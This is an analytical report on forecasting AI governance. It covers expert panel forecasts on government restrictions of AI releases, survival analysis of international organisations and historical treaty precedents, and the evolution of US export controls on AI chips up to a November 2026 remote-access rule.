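The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports longer-range forecasts from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. That wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. After three waves, the institute counted 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists on the panel, along with 60 superforecasters (people with an accurate record in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

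The institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 (as did the median superforecaster) and 75% by 2034. If each date means the end of the year, the experts' figures imply that the yearly chance of a restriction, if none has happened yet, is about 11% until the end of 2028, 18% in 2029 and 2030, and 16% from 2031 to 2034.

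The three dates describe a typical expert's uncertainty rather than the disagreement among experts, which can be much larger. In the early waves, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the EU might act first, under powers it would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

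On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The decision follows from the question's wording, but foreign customers still lost access. The 2030 median therefore covers only government intervention before a model's release, which is just part of the risk of intervention.

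The median may also be too late if AI improves faster than the panel expected, because the dangers that would lead a government to block a release could arrive sooner. In the early waves, only 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated.

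LEAP also covered accidents, but its threshold was much higher than the 2023 workshop's: at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, compared with 70% from the median superforecaster and 35% from the public. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031. The workshop's 80% by 2030 was for a less severe event, which might do no more than worry a minister. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10, which dealt with AI's benefits and had no new forecast on regulation.

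### What European experts wanted and what they expected

The Delphi method is an older way to collect expert judgment. Organisers send experts a questionnaire to answer anonymously, summarise the answers, and let everyone revise their own in the next round. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful participant to dominate, and the group often moves towards agreement. A Policy Delphi also uses several rounds, but it is meant to bring out disagreements about what governments should do. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used a Delphi with 24 US experts to look for the most promising measures against such harms. In *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney instead sought predictions from six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who followed the IDEA protocol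 ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance between April and June 2024. They invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part: 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profits. The experts did not see the full results of the first round or revise their answers, so the study resembles two linked surveys more than a classic Delphi.

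In the first round, the experts rated the probability and desirability of several statements from 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) to 5. The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
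| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| The European AI Office will become a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Safety concerns will severely restrict larger models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability–probability gap and conclude that the experts saw the most desirable policies as among the least feasible. Global governance partly supports this, since it had the highest desirability rating and a probability rating below the midpoint. But that probability rating, 2.91, is close to neutral, with 37% of respondents calling global governance unlikely or very unlikely and 28% calling it likely or very likely. The experts gave the lowest probability to restrictions on large models, which they only mildly favored. The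 ratings are better evidence that the experts' hopes exceeded their expectations than that they ruled out the policies they most wanted.

The experts ranked enforcement as most important for keeping EU rules effective as AI changes. They gave money and staff for the AI Office and national authorities 4.44 out of 5 for importance, compared with 3.61 for a technology-neutral definition of AI. If they are right, a forecaster should pay more attention to regulators' budgets than to the wording of the law. Ojanen and colleagues warn that the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications the European Commission proposed in 2025, could remove some enforcement tools.

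They also count the lack of concrete restrictions on large models as support for the panel's forecast. That is generous, since "the next few years" has no end date and "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 40%. Having few respondents from industry may also have made the panel more hopeful about formal regulation.

### How the forecasts scored

The next table lists the main forecasts that have a date. "Apparently" marks outcomes that depend on how a judge reads the question or that are not yet confirmed by an official resolution.

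| Forecast | Source | Made | Probability | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Kokotajlo | August 2021 | None given | Began in October 2022 |
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | Aldred | May 2023 | 15% | Apparently yes; later revoked |
| US limits on compute capacity by 2027 | Aldred | May 2023 | 15% | Apparently no |
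| US limits on models calling their own interfaces by 2027 | Aldred | May 2023 | 7% | Apparently no |
| US president opposes an AI race by 2025 | Aldred | May 2023 | 8.5% | Apparently no |
| Three leading companies jointly promise restraint before 2027 | Aldred | May 2023 | 50% | Disputable |
| US enforces usage-tracking firmware on chips by 2028 | Aldred | May 2023 | 7% | Open |
| US–China treaty on training runs by 2030 | Aldred | May 2023 | 16% | Open |
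| US law regulating AI before 2026 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 5% | Apparently no |
| US law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | June 2025 | 1% | Apparently no |
| New US controls on AI chips, cloud access or weights in 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | July 2025 | 56% | Apparently no |
| US safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Manifold | May 2026 | 26% | Open until 31 December |
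| US, UK or EU restricts a model's release by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | 50% | Open |

Seven forecasts about the US government have both a probability and an apparent outcome, and on these the forecasters did no better than someone who gave every event a 0% chance. The forecasters' average Brier score is 0.15, while always answering 0% would have scored 0.14, with a single miss on the reporting of training runs. On a strict reading, the reporting duty would not count, and the forecasters' average would improve to 0.05, but always answering 0% would score a perfect 0. Tetlock's specialists had similar trouble beating a simple benchmark on policy changes.

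Seven forecasts are far too few to rank forecasters, and two of them concern nearly the same event. They all come from a few years in which Congress left most AI policy to the executive branch. The only apparent Yes came from an executive order, which the next president revoked within hours of taking office. Always answering No could be a bad strategy under a Congress that wanted to legislate.

Short horizons also make the results a weak guide to the long run. If one forecaster in May 2023 had put the annual hazard of US compute limits at 1% and another had put it at 10%, their forecasts for limits by the end of 2026 would have been 4% and 32%. Having no limits by then would be only about 1.4 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, although their forecasts for limits by 2048 would be 22% and 93%.

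## What do earlier institutions and treaties say about how long AI regimes may last?

AI policy has too short a record to show how long its institutions last. But states have been founding international organisations since 1815, and hundreds of these have ended. A forecaster can measure how often they end and then judge how closely AI bodies resemble them. The usual method is survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis.

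### How survival analysis works

Many of the organisations in any sample still exist, and nobody knows how long they will last. Suppose a researcher follows five:

| Body | Years observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Ended |
| B | 4 | Still exists |
| C | 10 | Ended |
| D | 12 | Still exists |
| E | 30 | Still exists |

The two that ended lasted 6.5 years on average, but this figure excludes the three survivors. Statisticians call the survivors' lifetimes "censored" because they know only that these are longer than the years observed. To use this partial information, they add up the exposure time, which is the years in which each body could have ended: 3 + 4 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 59 years. Two endings in 59 years give an average hazard of 3.4% a year.

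A survival curve shows what share of bodies reach each age. The standard version, the Kaplan–Meier curve, falls only when a body ends. At age 3, one of five bodies ended, so the curve drops to 4/5, or 80%. Body B leaves the calculation at age 4 because nobody has observed it past that age. At age 10, one of the remaining three ended, so the curve drops to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

To find out which features make an ending more or less likely, researchers often use the Cox proportional hazards model. It assumes that a body's hazard at age t is

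h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is the hazard of a baseline body at that age, each x is a feature such as the number of members, and each β measures that feature's effect. The estimates come from comparing each body that ended with all the others that had reached the same age and still existed. A β of 0.69 doubles the hazard and a β of −0.69 halves it. The basic model also assumes that a feature has the same effect at every age, which researchers need to check.

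### Which organisations last?

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. Like the 6.5 years above, that average is flawed because it leaves out the survivors. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) included surviving organisations in its sample of 150 and found a median survival of about 65 years.

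Young organisations are the most vulnerable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 51% of the organisations that ended did so within 20 years of their founding, and that the survival curve flattens at about age 50. This may be because organisations grow stronger as they gain expertise and as governments adapt to their rules. But the same pattern would appear if some organisations were fragile from the start and ended first. Evidence from the First World War gives some support to the second explanation. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, those that survived the war and its aftermath had an average age of 23, and the rest had an average age of 22.

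Political shocks greatly affect how long international organisations last. About 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. The annual hazard was about 3.4% in the 1940s and 0.5% in the 1980s. In a later article, *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) concluded that external shocks are a leading immediate cause of endings. Anyone forecasting 25 years ahead therefore has to guess how many of those years will resemble the 1940s.

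An organisation's subject also affects how long it lasts. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, technical and scientific organisations have a hazard of ending about 40% lower than economic ones (β = −0.507). Security organisations have a hazard about 1.8 times that of economic ones if mergers and replacements don't count as endings. Governments often abandon a security body when the threat that prompted it disappears, but they still need common postal rates or units of measurement after a war. The Universal Postal Union of 1874 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures of 1875 both survived two world wars.

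Each additional member state is associated with a hazard of ending that is about 3% lower, though this may partly reflect successful organisations attracting more members. Global organisations also outlast regional ones, but it is unclear by how much. In the model, European organisations have seven times the hazard of global ones, holding constant the number of members and the rules on who may join. Few real organisations could be matched that way, since most global ones are open to every state and regional ones are not. The gap in the raw shares is smaller, with 28% of global organisations having ended, compared with 41% of regional ones.

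Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design helps it survive. Organisations with more than 50 staff had a 77% to 90% lower hazard of dying, depending on the statistical model. Large staffs can broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for money. Most flexibility clauses, such as rules for amendment or withdrawal, made no detectable difference to survival. Majority voting was a partial exception, associated with a higher risk of dying in the first years and a lower risk later.

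The result on staff probably overstates how much a large staff helps an organisation survive. Exact staff numbers were missing for 50 of the 150 organisations, mostly ones that had ended. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, so some organisations that ended may count as small only because they left few records. Governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and those would probably last longer anyway.

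Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. The League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, ended because of the Second World War, German rearmament and the end of the Cold War, respectively. Governments dissolved the fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, after its field changed rapidly and UNESCO began to compete with it. The bureau is a worrying precedent for an AI agency because it dealt with computing and ended without a war.

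### What happens when members leave?

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) tested whether international organisations collapse after an important country leaves. Across 532 organisations, a single departure had no detectable effect on survival, and in 40% of cases the country later rejoined. The risk of an organisation dying was about three times as high when a third of its members left as when few or none did.

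They also found that organisations were much less likely to die after a regional power left, and suggested that the shock can lead to reform. The evidence for this is weak, because regional powers left in only 39 organisation-years (one organisation observed for one year). None of the organisations died in the same year, but organisations died in just 0.7% of all organisation-years, so only about 0.3 deaths would be expected among those 39 even if the departures had no effect.

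A small group of chip-producing countries could take little reassurance from these averages. If one of three members left, the agreement would lose a third of its membership and no longer meet the usual definition of an international organisation.

### Existing on paper

An organisation can end while its work continues. Of the 218 organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as having ended, governments replaced 61 with successors and merged 40 into other bodies. If those cases count as survival, the share of organisations that ended falls from 39% to 21%. Whether the IAEA will exist in 2050 is therefore a different question from whether anyone will still inspect nuclear plants.

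Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified about 52% of international economic organisations since 1950 as functioning, 10% as essentially dead and 38% as "zombies", which continue to exist but do very little. Only about 58% of those not dead were therefore functioning. Some inactive organisations revive. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012, although under the usual rule it would have counted as dead after ten years of inactivity.

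In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's current level of meetings and activities with its own past level. Forecasters could do the same for AI bodies by recording how often each one meets and what it publishes, and could write questions about this activity as well as about whether the body exists.

### Will a three-year-old body last another 25 years?

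Suppose an AI body has lasted three years, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that it lasts 25 more. She doesn't know its annual hazard, f, so she starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of f was before she saw the record.

One option is a uniform prior, which treats every hazard from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of surviving k years is then the average of (1 − f)^k over all those values, which is 1/(k + 1). The chance of reaching year 3 is 1/4 and the chance of reaching year 28 is 1/29. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of lasting 25 more years for a body that has already lasted three:

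(1/29) ÷ (1/4) = 4/29, or 14%

Another forecaster has studied older organisations and expects a hazard of about 2% a year. She holds this view as firmly as if she had already watched 50 years of comparable experience with one ending. In mathematical terms her prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49, and the chance of surviving k years is 49/(49 + k). Her answer is

(49/77) ÷ (49/52) = 52/77, or 68%

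Both forecasters have seen the same three years of evidence, and neither made an arithmetic mistake. The table adds two more priors, each also weighted as 50 years of evidence, and shows that the three-year record barely changes any of them.

| Prior | Chance of 25 years, before any record | Chance of 25 more years, after surviving 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards equally likely | 4% | 14% |
| About 5% a year | 35% | 37% |
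| About 2% a year | 66% | 68% |
| About 0.7% a year | 87% | 87% |

If the body survived for 24 years, the two forecasters would still disagree about its future. The first would give it a 50% chance of lasting another 25 years, and the second would give it 74%.

The uniform prior implies that half of all new bodies end in their first year, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that only 47 of 561 organisations, or 8%, ended in their first decade, a hazard of about 0.9% a year. The 0.7% in the last row is the rate von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found after excluding mergers and replacements. A prior of 2% is therefore fairly pessimistic for an ordinary international organisation. It may suit an AI body, which is likely to be new, politically contested and exposed to rapid technical change, though nobody can check this yet.

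The 68% also includes cases where the body exists but does not function. If surviving bodies functioned as often as Gray's economic organisations, the chance that the body would exist and function after 25 years would be about 39% (68% × 58%).

A larger problem is that these numbers come from a set of organisations that excludes most current AI institutions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out organisations set up by other organisations, which excludes the scientific panel on AI because the UN General Assembly created it. She notes that an earlier study found these offshoots died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. US chip rules don't count because they are the law of a single country, and an agreement between only the United States and China would fall short of the three-member minimum.

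### The usual precedents

Writers on AI governance usually reason from a few famous cases rather than from hundreds of obscure ones. These famous cases differ in how long agreement took, who controlled the technology and how anyone could tell whether members were complying.

**The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, when five states had the bomb. It let those five keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with what each government has declared. For years they concentrated on declared sites, but the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons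 programme after the 1991 Gulf War showed that this approach could miss undeclared work.

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Only four of the 218 endings of international organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted happened because a founding treaty expired. A fixed term in an AI treaty would be a reason to expect renegotiation, but only a weak reason to expect the treaty to end.

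Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. Chips also emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. But AI may be easier to control in one respect, because fewer manufacturers supply it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

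**CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement.** From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. It covered long lists of goods, so the time taken to reach agreement can't be measured from a single date. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors. Members agreed on the lists, enforced them through their own licensing systems, and needed one another's consent for exceptions. This left room for evasion, and in the 1980s the United States discovered that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

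CoCom lasted about 45 years because its members held most of the relevant technology and agreed on the adversary. It ended with the Cold War, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia as a member. Each government decides for itself what to license, and changes to the common lists need consensus. Debre and Dijkstra count 42 member states and only 13 staff, which would put the Arrangement in the group with the higher risk of ceasing to exist.

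If a forecaster had asked in 1985 whether a multilateral export-control body would exist in 2000, the answer would have been yes, even though the purpose of the controls had changed by then. In Krasner's terms, the regime had ended, because its members had given up the norm of denying technology to a common adversary. A foreign customer can use an AI chip remotely without importing it, unlike the goods CoCom usually controlled. China is also a much bigger market for chip companies than the Soviet bloc was for Western manufacturers, so controls cost the exporting countries more.

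**The Montreal Protocol.** Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. In 1974, researchers warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. A small number of chemical companies produced most CFCs. Countries report their production and trade, and scientists can check the reports by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, such measurements revealed unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, which researchers later traced largely to eastern China.

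The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of these precedents because every country joined and production of the main chemicals collapsed. But manufacturers could develop substitutes that cooled a refrigerator just as well, whereas governments that want powerful AI have no harmless substitute for it. Unlike secret production of those chemicals, a secret training run also leaves no trace in the air that a distant laboratory could measure.

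The next table shows when an AI treaty would arrive if it took as long as each of these agreements, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Agreement | Starting point | Years to agreement | Same interval from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 19 | 2041 |
| IAEA, 1957 | First bomb test, 1945 | 12 | 2034 |
| NPT, 1968 | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 30 | 2052 |
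| NPT, 1968 | First bomb test, 1945 | 23 | 2045 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Development of CFCs, 1928 | 59 | 2081 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone warning, 1974 | 13 | 2035 |

These projections are not very informative. The dates span 47 years, and much of that spread comes from the choice of which event in the older history corresponds to ChatGPT. The projections also assume that there will be a treaty, since the table contains only technologies that got one.

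### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" appears often and attracts heavy criticism. Critics point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software that spreads easily, the speed of AI development and the importance of private companies. They also say that governments don't agree about the dangers of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

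Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even between very different technologies. It can give analysts concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry. It can make ambitious proposals respectable, because governments once seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international authority. It can also help people avoid past mistakes. In 1946 the United States proposed such an authority in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, say Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

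This is a good defence of using nuclear history to design policy, but not of using it to set probabilities. Negotiators can learn from the Baruch Plan to avoid terms that lock in one side's lead, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how often negotiators learn that lesson. Hatz's review also includes only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so it can't show how many researchers considered the comparison and dropped it. Some of the works acknowledge the limits. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, warn that nuclear history is a single case.

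### Several weak analogies or none?

Because no single precedent fits AI well, several of the proposals that Hatz reviews combine features of different institutions. A forecaster can similarly average estimates based on different periods. Suppose three people use Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's death rates to estimate the chance that an organisation survives 25 years. The first expects a period like the 1980s and would say 88%, the second expects one like the 1990s and would say 61%, and the third expects one like the 1940s and would say 42%. The average is 64%.

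The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores. If the organisation survives, the three forecasts have an average score of 0.17, while the 64% average forecast scores 0.13. If it ends, the figures are 0.44 and 0.41. One of the three will beat the average forecast, but nobody knows in advance which one.

Precedents may all bias a forecast in the same direction, which is the case against using any of them. If AI changes faster than every earlier technology, adding more precedents won't correct the error. The famous cases are also less independent than they look, and may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence. The IAEA and the NPT belong to one regime, Wassenaar grew out of CoCom, and the Cold War shaped all four.

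Famous institutions and treaties are a biased sample for estimating how long AI regimes may last. People remember the NPT and the Montreal Protocol because they lasted, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises research on institutional durability for the same focus on survivors. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are common, but hardly anyone mentions the defunct Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. A forecaster who took her base rate from the famous cases would expect AI institutions to last far longer than one who also counted institutions that no longer exist.

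Selection and shared history are good reasons to distrust a short list of well-known treaties, but they are weaker objections to the full record of 561 organisations, which includes failures and covers two centuries. A forecaster who rejects that record too still needs a prior, and the uniform prior gives a new body a 91% chance of ending within ten years, whereas 8% of the organisations in the record did. The 91% figure would be a better starting point only if AI were extraordinarily different from everything before it. It is more reasonable to start from the broad record and use judgment to decide how much to raise the hazard for a body that is small, concerned with security or dependent on a few rival states.

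## How have AI chip controls changed, and how can their future be projected?

The US government alone sets its chip controls, so the record of international organisations is only an indirect guide to how long the controls will last. The controls also have their own record, which is short enough to list nearly in full.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS released its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, requiring a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China. Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, responded by selling versions for China with slower connections between chips, which kept them under the limit. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered these versions by setting a limit on performance density instead. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, as Mondaq reports, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters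 or ultimate parent was in China.

Two more rules dealt with the supply chain. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and on some chipmaking equipment built abroad. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories check more carefully who had designed the advanced chips they produced.

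BIS published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 15 January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import chips without limit. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company with BIS's broadest approval could build data centres worldwide, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the company had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

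Companies never had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Its main duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced shortly before then that it would not enforce them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Older controls stayed in force, but exporters weren't sure which ones still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had to confirm in June 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

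The government also changed its policy on individual chips. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China, including the more powerful H200. The exporter must show that the sale won't take factory capacity away from US customers and that the buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip.

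A broader export rule, which extended BIS's restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, lasted even less time. BIS published it in September 2025 and suspended it for a year starting 41 days later (BIS, 2025).

| Date | Action | Direction | How long it lasted, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First licence requirement for advanced AI chips | Tightening | In force for 4 years 2 months; technical test replaced after a year |
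| October 2023 | Density test; more countries and Chinese-owned buyers | Tightening | In force for 3 years 1 month |
| December 2024 | Memory and chipmaking equipment | Tightening | In force for 2 years |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tightening | 4 months until non-enforcement; 22 months on paper |
| January 2025 | Checks by chip factories | Tightening | In force for nearly 2 years |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tightening | 3 months until the government promised licences |
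| May 2025 | Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Loosening | 18 months, until formal rescission |
| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Loosening | 6 months, until a wider loosening |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tightening | 41 days until suspension |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Loosening | In force for nearly 11 months |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access; licences for five countries | Mostly tightening | In force for 2 weeks |

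Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The rules do cover a wider range of products, countries and companies than before, but their limit on performance has loosened. The best chip that a company in China can legally buy is now the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, almost seven times the H20's 2,368. A forecast that US controls will "tighten" therefore needs to specify whether "tighten" refers to the scope of the rules or to the limit on performance.

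### What does the November 2026 rule control?

BIS filed its latest rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, when it was published in the Federal Register. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around shipment limits by using chips remotely in third countries. It requires a licence once a foreign data centre gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes access to more than 12 million TPP.

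An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and 758 H100s would exceed the limit of 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also exceed it. Either quantity is a small amount of compute for a leading AI developer. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's compute threshold.

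The rule requires a supplier to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit simply by dividing a large training run among several linked buildings. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend content and products. Data centres that already serve listed customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

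BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. WilmerHale reports that BIS interprets an existing rule to require a licence when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that it wants violators to report themselves. According to the *National Law Review*, BIS says this prohibition dates from 2023. Many companies had assumed that renting was legal.

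Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to forbidden buyers. Recipients with a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries that need licences at about 45, up from about 40. BIS has relaxed its policy towards the United Arab Emirates, and since July 2026 has presumed that it will approve most licences for chip exports there.

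The November rule also formally ends the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) still described the new rule as in force on 1 December. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule after that.

US chip controls now cover use as well as shipment. In 2022 they depended on where a chip was going. BIS began to consider the nationality of the buyer's parent company in 2023, and the identity of the people using the chip's computing power in 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion, much like shipping the chips to China.

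This change means that a projection has to count the compute Chinese companies can use anywhere, instead of the chips inside China. It also makes enforcement harder, because a data centre can take on new customers without shipping anything that customs officers could stop. The new controls also rest on less certain legal authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed the bill. A court could therefore strike down the new controls without affecting the old ones.

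China's access to compute in the long run depends mainly on whether Washington reverses the controls, how many chips smugglers get past them, how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, and how many chips China makes itself.

### How likely is Washington to reverse the controls?

The rules in the table give a rough estimate of how often individual measures are reversed. By early December 2026, the eight tightenings had been in force for a combined 11.9 years, counting the Diffusion Rule, the H20 requirement and the Affiliates Rule only until the government stopped applying them. Those three reversals imply a rate of about 25% a year. If the January 2026 loosening also counts as a reversal of the 2022 policy of refusing licences, the rate is about 36%.

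The evidence is probably weaker than both figures suggest. All three reversals came between May and November 2025, under a president who was negotiating with China over trade, so they may reflect one political situation. The rate could be much lower under another administration, or higher if chips become a regular subject of bargaining.

The requirement for some kind of licence to send the most advanced chips to China has never lapsed, but four years is very little evidence. Even a requirement with a 51% chance of ending each year would have a 5% chance of surviving this long. A forecaster therefore needs a prior, as with the three-year-old AI body discussed earlier. CoCom lasted about 45 years, which suggests a roughly 2% chance of ending each year, while the reversals of 2025 might justify 10%. If each prior has the weight of 50 years of evidence, the chance that the requirement lasts another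 14 years is 79% with a prior of 2%, 55% with 5% and 30% with 10%.

Current politics could push the hazard in either direction. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, and senators from both parties want stricter enforcement. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December that the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that weeks earlier President Trump had suggested allowing China to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

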